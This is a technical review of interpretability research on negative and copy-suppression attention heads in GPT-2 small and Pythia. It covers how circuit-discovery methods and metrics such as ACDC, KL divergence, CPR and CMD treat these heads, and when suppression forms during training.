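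The simpler circuit may look better because its omissions cancel out. Leaving out negative heads raises the logit difference, and leaving out backup heads probably lowers it, since several of them copy names even in the intact model. Removing just the two negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07, so it overshoots the model by 0.51 instead of falling short by 0.46. The size of the gap hardly changes, although the circuit has lost two of the heads with the strongest direct effects on the answer.

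Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compares what is left:

```
incompleteness(K) = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |
```

"Interpretability in the Wild" calls a circuit complete if the circuit and the full model still perform about equally well after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Its example is a model that runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. One sub-circuit alone is faithful, meaning it performs as well as the full model. But it is not complete, because removing all its heads leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the model still answers correctly using the other sub-circuit.

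The same thing happens in IOI. When the three name movers are removed, self-repair limits the model's loss of logit difference to about 5%, but the simpler circuit has no other heads that copy names.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The 26-head circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, and the simpler circuit did badly on both. The greedy search found large mismatches in both circuits, up to 3.09 in the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret most of them.

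The 26-head circuit does better than the simpler circuit on the completeness test, but mostly because it includes backup heads. The simpler circuit failed because it scored much lower than the damaged model, which is what missing backup heads would cause. Missing negative heads would instead make it score too high.

A third test, minimality, is better evidence that the negative heads belong in the circuit. It measures whether removing each head changes the circuit's score after some other set of heads has been removed. A change in either direction counts, so a negative head can pass. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing the two negative heads together changed the score by 0.97, or 27%.

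### Why ACDC discards negative heads

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges at the level of detail the paper used.

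ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the signal from an altered prompt, which in IOI has unrelated names. If this costs less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge for good. The cost depends on the score:

```
logit difference:  remove if  F(H) − F(H without edge) < τ
KL divergence:     remove if  D(H without edge) − D(H) < τ
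```

H is what remains of the graph, F is its logit difference and D is its KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

Removing the edge from head 10.7 to the output raises the logit difference, so the left side of the first rule is negative. The threshold τ is always positive, so ACDC removes the edge whatever value τ takes. This explains why Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative name movers when they maximized logit difference. Maximizing logit difference also produced some small graphs with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

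KL divergence increases when a circuit's predictions move away from the model's in either direction, so removing a negative head increases it. But the increase was small. With τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all from the published circuit and none of them negative. Conmy and colleagues had to lower τ to 0.00398 before ACDC kept the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. At that setting it kept 443 edges, including some from heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

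They count these extra heads as errors but warn that the published circuit is not a fully reliable reference. The large mismatches from the greedy search are a good reason to heed that warning, and some of the extra heads may really contribute.

They also tried two rules that could keep negative heads without using KL divergence:

- Match the model's logit difference, removing an edge unless this moves the graph's score further from the model's. This was unstable, and in one run the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the graph scores above the model, removing a useful edge brings it closer, so the edges that survive depend on the order of the search.
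- Keep any edge whose removal changes the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. This treats promoting and suppressing edges alike, but on IOI it recovered the published circuit even less well than maximizing the logit difference did.

Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed score they tried. They also compared their method, ACDC, with the older Head Importance Score for Pruning, which ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effect. They measured how well each method recovered the edges of the published IOI circuit, with 1 as a perfect score. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference lowered ACDC's result from 0.87 to 0.59 but raised the older method's from 0.79 to 0.84. This suggests that the sign of an effect matters, but they don't break the figures down by type of head, so the negative heads may account for only a little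 of the difference.

### Finding heads without a score

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, avoided the problem by not measuring effects on the answer at all. They ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and on altered prompts in which a third name replaces the repeated one. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs from only ten prompts, then labeled each head's output on each prompt with its strongest feature. A head that takes part in the task should have some labels that appear only on IOI prompts:

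```
score of a head = labels seen only on IOI prompts / all its labels
```

This score does not depend on whether a head raises or lowers a logit. The method found both 10.7 and 11.10, along with 2.2, a previous-token head.

It also selected 40 heads, so at least 14 of them are not in the published circuit. O'Neill and Bui chose the cutoff that agreed best with the published circuit, but a researcher studying a new task would have no published circuit to compare against. The score also shows only that a head's output differs between the two kinds of prompt, and later components might not use that difference. To learn that head 10.7 lowers a logit, someone would still need to measure its effect.

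O'Neill and Bui then measured a logit difference of 3.62 for their circuit, against 3.55 for the full model, and describe this as an improvement. But a circuit meant to explain what the model does should match the model's logit difference, so exceeding it is also an error, though a small one here.

They also remeasured the published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues had, and the results disagree:

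| Measured by | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| Conmy and colleagues | 4.11 | 3.24 | 79% |
| O'Neill and Bui | 3.55 | 4.11 | 116% |

The teams used different prompts and replaced activations outside the circuit with different values, which may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used average activations over prompts with unrelated names, while O'Neill and Bui used activations from prompts with the subject's name swapped. The choice of replacement activations can therefore affect whether a circuit appears to lack promoting heads or negative ones.

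### Why probability can hide suppression

Probability is a natural score for a circuit, but it is a poor one for finding suppression because it cannot go above 1 or below 0. Suppose that a model chooses between two words. Its promoting parts add 5 to the logit difference and its negative parts subtract 1.5, leaving 3.5. Removing the negative parts and removing the same amount of promotion have very different effects on the probability of the correct word:

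| Change | Logit difference | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| Remove the negative parts | 5.0 | 0.993 |
| Remove 1.5 of promotion | 2.0 | 0.881 |

Both changes move the logit difference by 1.5, but the loss of promotion changes the probability four times as much. A researcher who keeps only components with large effects on probability could easily drop the negative ones.

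In IOI, the probability has more room to rise, because GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. But some experiments start from an altered prompt and insert activations from the original one to see which of them restore the answer. If the altered prompt uses unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" should start close to zero, so a suppressing head can hardly lower it further. For example, if the logit difference, which has no upper or lower limit, starts at −5, subtracting 1.5 from it lowers the probability by 0.005, while adding 1.5 raises the probability by 0.023.

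### Two aims and two scores

In the same example, a circuit with all the promoting parts and none of the negative ones has a logit difference of 5, which is 143% of the model's. Whether that is a good result depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different aims, and give each aim its own score. Both start from the ratio

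```
f(C) = [ m(C) − m(empty) ] / [ m(model) − m(empty) ]
```

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If the empty model scores 0, the circuit in the example has f = 5/3.5 = 1.43.

Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarize the curve in two ways:

```
CPR = area under f                 (higher is better)
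CMD = area between f and 1         (lower is better)
```

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and CMD for integrated circuit-model distance. At the size where f is 1.43, the example circuit adds more to CPR than a perfect copy of the model would, but it also adds 0.43 to the distance that CMD measures.

CPR suits a researcher who wants to know which components produce a behavior, perhaps to strengthen it. Negative components don't help with that, and adding them makes the circuit larger. CMD suits someone who wants to explain the model's whole method, including any components that suppress the answer. It also suits unwanted behavior, where a circuit that performs the behavior more strongly than the model would be misleading. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid but note that some studies mix them, for example by looking for components with any effect and then treating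 a higher score as better.

CMD still does not guarantee that a method will find negative components early. Split the example's promoting parts into three that add 3, 1 and 1, and keep one negative part that subtracts 1.5. Methods that add these parts in different orders produce different curves:

| Order of adding the parts | Logit difference after each | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, −1.5 | 3, 4, 5, 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
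| 3, 1, −1.5, 1 | 3, 4, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3, −1.5, 1, 1 | 3, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

CPR is highest when the negative part is added last. CMD is best when the negative part is added just in time to prevent the largest overshoot. Both scores are worst when the parts are ranked by the size of their effects, because this adds the negative part early and makes the small circuits too weak.

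A single circuit with no negative parts can still have f = 1 if it also leaves out 1.5 of promotion. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit may match the model in a similar way. A good CMD therefore shows that a circuit's score is close to the model's, but finding out whether the circuit includes the negative heads still requires inspecting it.

The benchmark scores also depend heavily on the replacement activations. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small when it used activations from altered prompts, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Random circuits had 0.75. The benchmark evaluates circuits with activations from altered prompts, which favors methods that use them too. A method trained to preserve the model's output while keeping few edges also reached 0.03 but did less well on CPR, as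 Mueller and colleagues had expected, because it doesn't specifically select components that help with the task. These scores describe whole circuits, so they are only indirect evidence of how well each method finds negative heads.

### AND, OR and inhibitory inputs

The direction of an ablation also affects what it can find. Noising starts from the original prompt and replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, while denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores original activations. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treated components as simple logic gates to work out which connections each direction can find. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input adds its own share.

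| Gate with two inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost, so both inputs are found | No change, so neither is found |
| OR | No change, so neither is found | Output restored, so both are found |
| ADDER | Output falls, so both are found | Output rises, so both are found |

Most circuit-finding methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. ACDC finds only one of a gate's two inputs, because once it discards one, the other becomes necessary. The search order determines which one it keeps. Gradient methods estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place, so they find neither.

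Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The noising and denoising circuits must be about the same size, or the method will mislabel some ADDER edges.

They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, which fits the idea that OR gates provide backup.

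Circuits from the combined method were more complete than noising circuits with the same number of edges, meaning that removing them damaged the model more. They were also more consistent between runs, but not clearly more faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the practical benefit is hard to show.

They say any circuit can be broken down into these three gates, but none of the gates has an inhibitory input. In an AND or OR gate, switching an input on can never switch the output off. An ADDER gate could describe a negative head that writes directly against a logit, if one of the added terms were negative. Both directions should then find the head, if the method looks for rises in the score as well as falls.

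Inhibition that blocks another component needs a different gate, such as B = A and not I, where I is the inhibitor. The same reasoning extends to it. Suppose that A is active only on the original prompt. What each direction finds then depends on when I is active:

| When the inhibitor is active | B on the original prompt | B on the altered prompt | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
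| Original prompt only | 0 | 0 | I | A |
| Altered prompt only | 1 | 0 | A and I | Neither |

In the upper row, I blocks B on the original prompt. Noising I unblocks B, but noising A changes nothing because B is already off. Denoising A turns B on because the altered prompt has no inhibitor, but denoising I changes nothing. Noising therefore finds only I, and denoising finds only A. The combined method would find both but misleadingly label I an AND edge and A an OR edge.

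The lower row is a case of double prevention, because on the original prompt something keeps the inhibitor off. This case behaves exactly like an AND gate, so noising alone can find it.

These cases are simpler than a real model, where inhibition is usually partial, but they show that a method can use both directions and include every relevant edge without revealing which edges inhibit. Identifying the inhibitory edges requires recording whether each intervention raised or lowered the receiving component's output.

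### Different circuits that do the same thing

A method that keeps a negative head in one run might drop it in another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much circuits vary when the task stays the same. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

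Circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens differently, because edges found in only one band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also made little difference. Repeated runs within one band produced different circuits that worked equally well.

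To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests correctly showed that these models used different components for the two rules.

They also found that many evaluations are too lenient. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing edges, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This could matter for a negative head selected for only one of its edges, because a lenient evaluation would also restore its direct effect on the logits.

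The comparisons treat each circuit as a whole, so they provide only indirect evidence about suppression. A head's absence from one ACDC circuit is weak evidence that the model does not use it. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. That would help with heads whose inclusion varies randomly between runs, but not with negative heads if the score used leads every run to discard them. Accuracy is also a weak test of suppression on a copying task, because a head that lowers the model's confidence in D without changing its top prediction has no effect on accuracy.

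### When a better score picks a worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least identifies the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness and behavior. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence from the full model's predictions, where lower is better. On all but one task, they measured behavior by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with better faithfulness had worse behavior.

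To separate this from any fault in the search, they made candidates by swapping components in and out of known circuits. Faithfulness misranked 6.1% of the pairs of edited IOI circuits when the replacement was activations from other prompts, 24.7% when it was averages, and 19.5% when it was zeros. The exception was a task that asks for a year later than a given one, where behavior was measured by how often the circuit gave a later year. With zeros, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of pairs on this task, and the circuit it ranked higher gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often. Among circuits from four automated methods, including ACDC, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs with activations from other prompts.

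Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it still works with the replaced inputs. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 pairs that had stayed misranked across tests. Because they selected these pairs, the 96% rate does not apply to misranked pairs in general, but it is good evidence that context can cause the problem.

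Copy suppression seems especially prone to this kind of distortion. Head 10.7 responds to what earlier heads predict, so an ablation that weakens their prediction will also weaken the suppression, even when the circuit includes head 10.7.

But the misranking rates probably overstate the problem for negative heads, because the behavioral measure compares only answers. Suppose one circuit includes the negative heads and another does not. On most IOI prompts both will answer "Mary", and the circuit without the negative heads may do so slightly more often. The circuit with them could still match the model's probabilities better, and KL divergence would correctly rank it higher. If the other circuit agreed with the model on a few more answers, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked. They acknowledge that the two measures need not agree. Their rates combine all kinds of components,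 so we can't tell from them how often negative heads cause this disagreement.

### Removing a circuit along with its backups

A circuit can be faithful without being necessary, since other components may take over when it is gone. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure necessity with a score they call "kill". With Y as the average logit difference, it is

```
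kill = [ Y(model) − Y(circuit removed) ] / [ Y(model) − Y(all candidates removed) ]
```

Circuits are chosen from the model's attention heads, and removing a head means replacing its activations with those from an altered prompt. A kill score of 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every head. A second score, "net", caps kill at 1 and subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so heads that every task depends on don't raise a circuit's score.

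Ranking heads by their separate effects works badly when some heads back up others. In GPT-2 small, removing the group of IOI name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.74, so the backups appeared more important. To correct for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues held some later components at their normal values so that they could not compensate, and averaged over many choices of which to hold. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

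Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, applies this to sets of heads. It samples sets, measures the damage from removing each one, and gradually favors heads in the sets whose removal does the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to small ones. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did better on kill and net than gradient-based methods, and at least as well as removing heads one at a time.

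The name mover result concerns backup heads, but copy suppression also hides part of the name movers' effect. Holding heads 10.7 and 11.10 at their normal values should therefore make the name movers look more important too.

The method may still not select the negative heads themselves, because JuntaLearner usually searches for sets whose removal lowers the logit difference, and removing a negative head raises it. Scoring by kill also favors leaving them out. In the example where promotion adds 5 to the logit difference and suppression subtracts 1.5, removing only the promoting parts leaves −1.5 if the negative parts don't react, which gives a kill of 143%. Adding the negative parts to the circuit reduces this to 100%. If the negative parts perform copy suppression and stop when the promotion stops, kill is about 100% with or without them.

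Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticize CPR for rewarding circuits that overshoot the model, and they report that JuntaLearner beat a recent competing method on CMD, kill and net. They also evaluated some older methods with two rankings, one by signed effect and one by absolute size. A signed ranking places strong negative heads at the bottom, below heads with no effect, while an absolute ranking places them near the top.

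## When suppression forms in training, and why

Head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's loss on average, which explains why training would keep it, but not why training builds a head to undo copying instead of making the earlier heads copy less.

### Four proposed reasons

Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that negative name movers help the model hedge, so that its mistakes cost less. McDougall and colleagues added three theories in 2023, which they call speculative, and suggested a test for each:

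| Theory | What suppression would do | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing overconfidence | Pull back predictions that are already so confident that more confidence gains little | When the head forms, the wrong words it suppresses have very high probabilities |
| Correcting naive copying | Remove words that earlier heads copy just because they have already occurred | Negative heads form when other heads start copying |
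| Cancelling self-copying | Oppose a tendency to repeat the current token, which tied embeddings create | Early in training, the head attends to the current token |

The hedging and overconfidence theories are nearly the same. Suppose a model chooses between two words and favors one by a logit difference of 5. Its loss is 0.007 if that word is right and 5.007 if it is wrong. A head that subtracts 1.5 from the difference adds 0.023 to the loss when the model is right and removes 1.48 when it is wrong. The head lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time. But a logit difference of 5 means the model gives the other word a probability of only 0.7%. If that probability were accurate, the head would raise the average loss, so hedging helps only if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

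The function words that head 10.7 hardly suppresses fit all three of McDougall and colleagues' theories. There is little reason for earlier heads to copy them. They also have shorter unembedding vectors than most tokens, which may make the model less confident about them and weakens the self-copying from tied embeddings.

McDougall and colleagues also warn that a head may form for one reason and later be useful mainly for another. For example, head 10.7's suppression of related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", may have developed after the head formed.

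### Entropy and calibration

To see how each head affects the model's certainty, McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of GPT-2 small's final predictions with and without that head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, but heads 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 raise it, 10.7 most of all. Head 8.10 is also one of the S-inhibition heads, which help with IOI, so a head can make the model less certain in general and still improve its performance on a particular task.

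Higher entropy is an improvement only if the model was too certain before. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a probability of 80% come next 80% of the time. An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too extreme, such as 90% for words that come next 80% of the time and 10% for words that come next 20% of the time.

McDougall and colleagues' overconfidence measure compares the model with one that is always completely certain. For predictions that come true with frequency a, it can be written as

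```
gap(a)         = model's average probability − a
extreme(a)     = the same gap for a model that is always certain
overconfidence = integral of gap × extreme / integral of extreme²
```

The result is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. The model in the example above has probabilities halfway between the true frequency and certainty. If this were true at every frequency, its overconfidence would be 0.5.

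By this measure, head 10.7 reduces overconfidence most noticeably, 11.10 and 8.10 also reduce it, and most heads increase it. But McDougall and colleagues write, in both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 published version, that removing 10.7's direct effect makes the model underconfident. This contradicts their plot, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Their statement is probably a mistake, since the plot agrees with the entropy results.

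The calibration results don't show why the head formed. If earlier heads copy too readily, the model will be overconfident about copied words, and a head that corrects the copying will also improve calibration. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on confidence may be incidental. Choosing between the theories requires evidence from models still in training.

### When Pythia prefers the wrong name

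*Copying Before Suppression* tracks how the Pythia models learn IOI, using checkpoints (copies of each model saved throughout training). Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct name has a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%.

Early in training, the models did worse than guessing. Pythia-160M's accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000. Pythia-410M reached a low of 29.3%, and Pythia-1B a low of 36.3%. Meanwhile, Pythia-160M's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine other training runs of the 160M model, with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders, all had the same dip, and their lows averaged 27.7%.

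At its low point, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. Its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts, so the dip means that the repeated name became more likely than the correct one, not that the model confidently predicted it.

The researchers looked for heads that cause this preference. In Pythia-160M, they selected 21 of the 144 heads and replaced their outputs at the end of the prompt with their average outputs over other prompts in which no name repeats. Those prompts covered many names, so the averages did not introduce a particular competing name. Replacing the selected heads, a different set in each model, improved the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B.

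In a further test on Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.09. The researchers also tried replacing 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers, and none of these replacements improved it by more than 0.06. The result was less clear in another 160M model that the researchers trained, where replacing the best of the 200 sets helped almost as much as replacing the selected heads.

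These heads copy whichever name they read at the first "John". When the researchers changed the name the heads read there, without changing the prompt, the logit of "John" in Pythia-160M fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3.

Copying probably favors "John" because the name occurs twice. The researchers also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost when its two occurrences match, but two occurrences raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. Ordinary copying therefore seems enough to explain the wrong preference.

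### The suppressing head comes later

By the end of training, head 8.9 in Pythia-160M strongly suppresses the repeated name. The researchers traced the same head back through earlier checkpoints:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
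| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head is almost inactive when the model's accuracy is lowest, but it is active 1,000 steps later, as accuracy recovers. In Pythia-410M, the corresponding head's attention to the repeated name rises from 0.06 to 0.72 over the same 1,000 steps.

This timing alone does not show that the head causes the recovery, so the researchers copied the head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the same head at the low point. They left the rest of the early model unchanged.

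| Model | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | At the end of training | Gap closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead closed at most 10.7% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below 50% in the two smaller models, so the early head was not just a weak version of the final one.

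The transplanted head used the early model's own activations, so much of the information it needs to find the repeated name must have existed by the low point. Missing information in earlier layers therefore doesn't seem to explain why suppression came later.

The transplant also doesn't show that the head responds to copying, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. A head that suppressed every repeated name, whether or not other heads had copied it, would improve the early model too. Repeating the transplant with the copying heads' outputs replaced would distinguish these two kinds of head, because one that responds to copying should then attend less to "John".

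Other components also contribute to the recovery. At the end of training, replacing head 8.9's output with an average lowers the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy remains at 78%. In Pythia-410M, transplanting the suppressing head together with eight heads that raise the correct name closes 88.1% of the gap.

The researchers' own 160M model has more frequent checkpoints, so they used it to compare groups of copying and suppressing heads under the same intervention. They first detected harm from the copying heads at step 1,800, but the suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000.

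The Pythia study doesn't directly explain GPT-2 small's negative name movers, because they lower the IOI score, while head 8.9 raises it. OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2, so nobody outside the company can trace head 10.7 back through training in the same way.

### Narrower checks in GPT-2 and OLMo

The closest substitutes are two models with GPT-2 small's design that Stanford researchers trained independently and released with checkpoints. At step 1,500, both gave the repeated name a higher logit than the other name. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without repetition improved their logit differences by 1.12 and 1.47. The heads that later mattered most had almost no effect at that step, but replacing their outputs at the end of training lowered the logit differences by 1.93 and 1.51.

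As in Pythia, a harmful response to repetition appears first and a helpful head later. But these experiments did not show that copying heads cause the early harm. The researchers also chose the later heads by their effect on the score, a method that could select a name mover as easily as a suppressing head.

In the OLMo-1B check, the researchers replaced the model's activations at the second "John" with activations from a prompt without repetition. This improved the logit difference by 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.14 at the end, so information about the repeated name went from slightly harmful to very useful. The check did not involve individual heads, so it doesn't show which components used that information.

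A factual-recall task gave a result closer to the one in Pythia. Each prompt states a fact about one subject, then a fact about another, and then asks about the first. During training, accuracy fell from 57% to 8% and later rose to 92%. A head that suppresses the wrong answer at the end of training had almost no effect during the dip. The researchers found no such reversal in a test of subject-verb agreement.

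### Suppression across checkpoints

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the idea that copying comes first. The researchers searched for circuits at each checkpoint of several Pythia models and scored the heads in those circuits for different behaviors. Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy-suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though at different speeds and with different strengths.

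The two studies are compatible. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the low point at step 2,000 comes after 4.2 billion tokens and the recovery at step 3,000 after 6.3 billion, both within the range that Tigges and colleagues report. Tigges and colleagues also scored only heads in their circuits, and they warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where models do the task badly, generally mean little. The early heads that cause the dip also differ from name movers, because they copy the repeated name instead of the correct one.

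Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia with IOI by lowering the wrong name's logit. In their account, earlier components raise both names' logits, and these heads then lower the logit of the name that occurs more often.

But some copy-suppression heads in Pythia oppose the correct name. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) selected the two best-matching heads in each model, using weight tests like those McDougall and colleagues applied to head 10.7. In Pythia-410M, these two heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, or 25% of its final value. Pythia-410M therefore has suppressing heads that lower its IOI score as well as one that raises it, and which kind a study finds depends on how it selects heads.

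Gupta and colleagues suggest that the harmful heads correct an overshoot. Using the logit lens, they found that in the middle layers, the average preference for the correct name rises above its final value and then falls. This happens in the Pythia models from 410M to 2.8B, but not in the 6.9B and 12B models. Across several training checkpoints of four models, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together.

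They acknowledge that this association does not show that suppression developed to correct the overshoot. Part of the association may be arithmetic. The overshoot is the highest value in the network minus the final one, so a late head that lowers the final value makes the overshoot larger. Suppression and the overshoot would then grow together even if the overshoot played no part in forming the head. The overshoot in the averages also disappears when the correct name's logit is compared with the average logit of all other tokens rather than with the repeated name's logit.

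Suppression also appears weaker in larger models. In Pythia-12B, the two heads that Gupta and colleagues selected lowered the logit difference by only 0.2. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their effects were much smaller than those in GPT-2. Larger models may copy more selectively and so have less to correct. McDougall and colleagues suggest instead that larger models spread the same behavior across more heads. Measuring two heads in every model can't distinguish these explanations, because two heads are a much smaller share of the 1,440 in Pythia-12B than of the 384 in Pythia-410M.

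### Which theories fit

Tied embeddings can't be the general reason, because suppression also forms in Pythia, which doesn't have them. The theory also predicts suppression of the current token, but head 10.7 suppresses "love" when the current token is "and". Tied embeddings might still make suppression stronger, since McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, which all have tied embeddings. The Stanford checkpoints could be used to test whether these heads attend to the current token early in training.

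The Pythia results also count against overconfidence as the reason head 8.9 formed. Just before the head became active, the repeated name in IOI prompts had an average probability of 2.4%, far below the range where more confidence barely lowers the loss. Removing a wrong word with that probability would lower the loss by only about 0.02. However, IOI prompts are a tiny part of a model's training data, and the model may have been overconfident about copied words elsewhere. A better test would be to measure the probabilities of the words the head suppresses in ordinary text, just as it forms.

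A model also wouldn't need a head that finds a particular word in the prompt to hedge in general, because entropy neurons can make all of its predictions less certain. An attention head could help with hedging if the model is overconfident mainly about copied words, but then the hedging and correction theories are much the same.

The Pythia results best fit the explanation that suppression heads form to correct naive copying. Copying heads first push the model toward the wrong name, then a suppression head develops, and putting its final weights into the early model partly repairs that model. But one kind of head would still come first if the two developed independently, so the order alone doesn't show that copying causes suppression to form.

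The training data alone might explain why copying forms before suppression, since a model may learn a common rule before a rare exception to it. *Copying Before Suppression* also trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. The answer was usually the last symbol, but if the last symbol repeated the first, the answer was the middle one. When 90% to 98% of examples followed the common rule, all ten models did worse than chance on the exceptions for part of training.

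The dip also depends on how frequent the exceptions are. When the researchers mixed IOI sentences into ordinary text, models had a temporary dip if IOI sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, but not 30%. Neither experiment examined suppressing heads, so they show how data can produce the dip but not how suppression forms.

Weakening copying during training would directly test whether suppression forms only to correct copying. If it does, suppression should appear later or remain weak.

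Such a test would not explain why training doesn't just reduce the copying. One possible reason is that the copying heads are useful elsewhere, so weakening them would hurt performance more than adding a later head that removes the bad copies. In the released Pythia-160M, the heads that caused the early dip eventually became helpful even on IOI.
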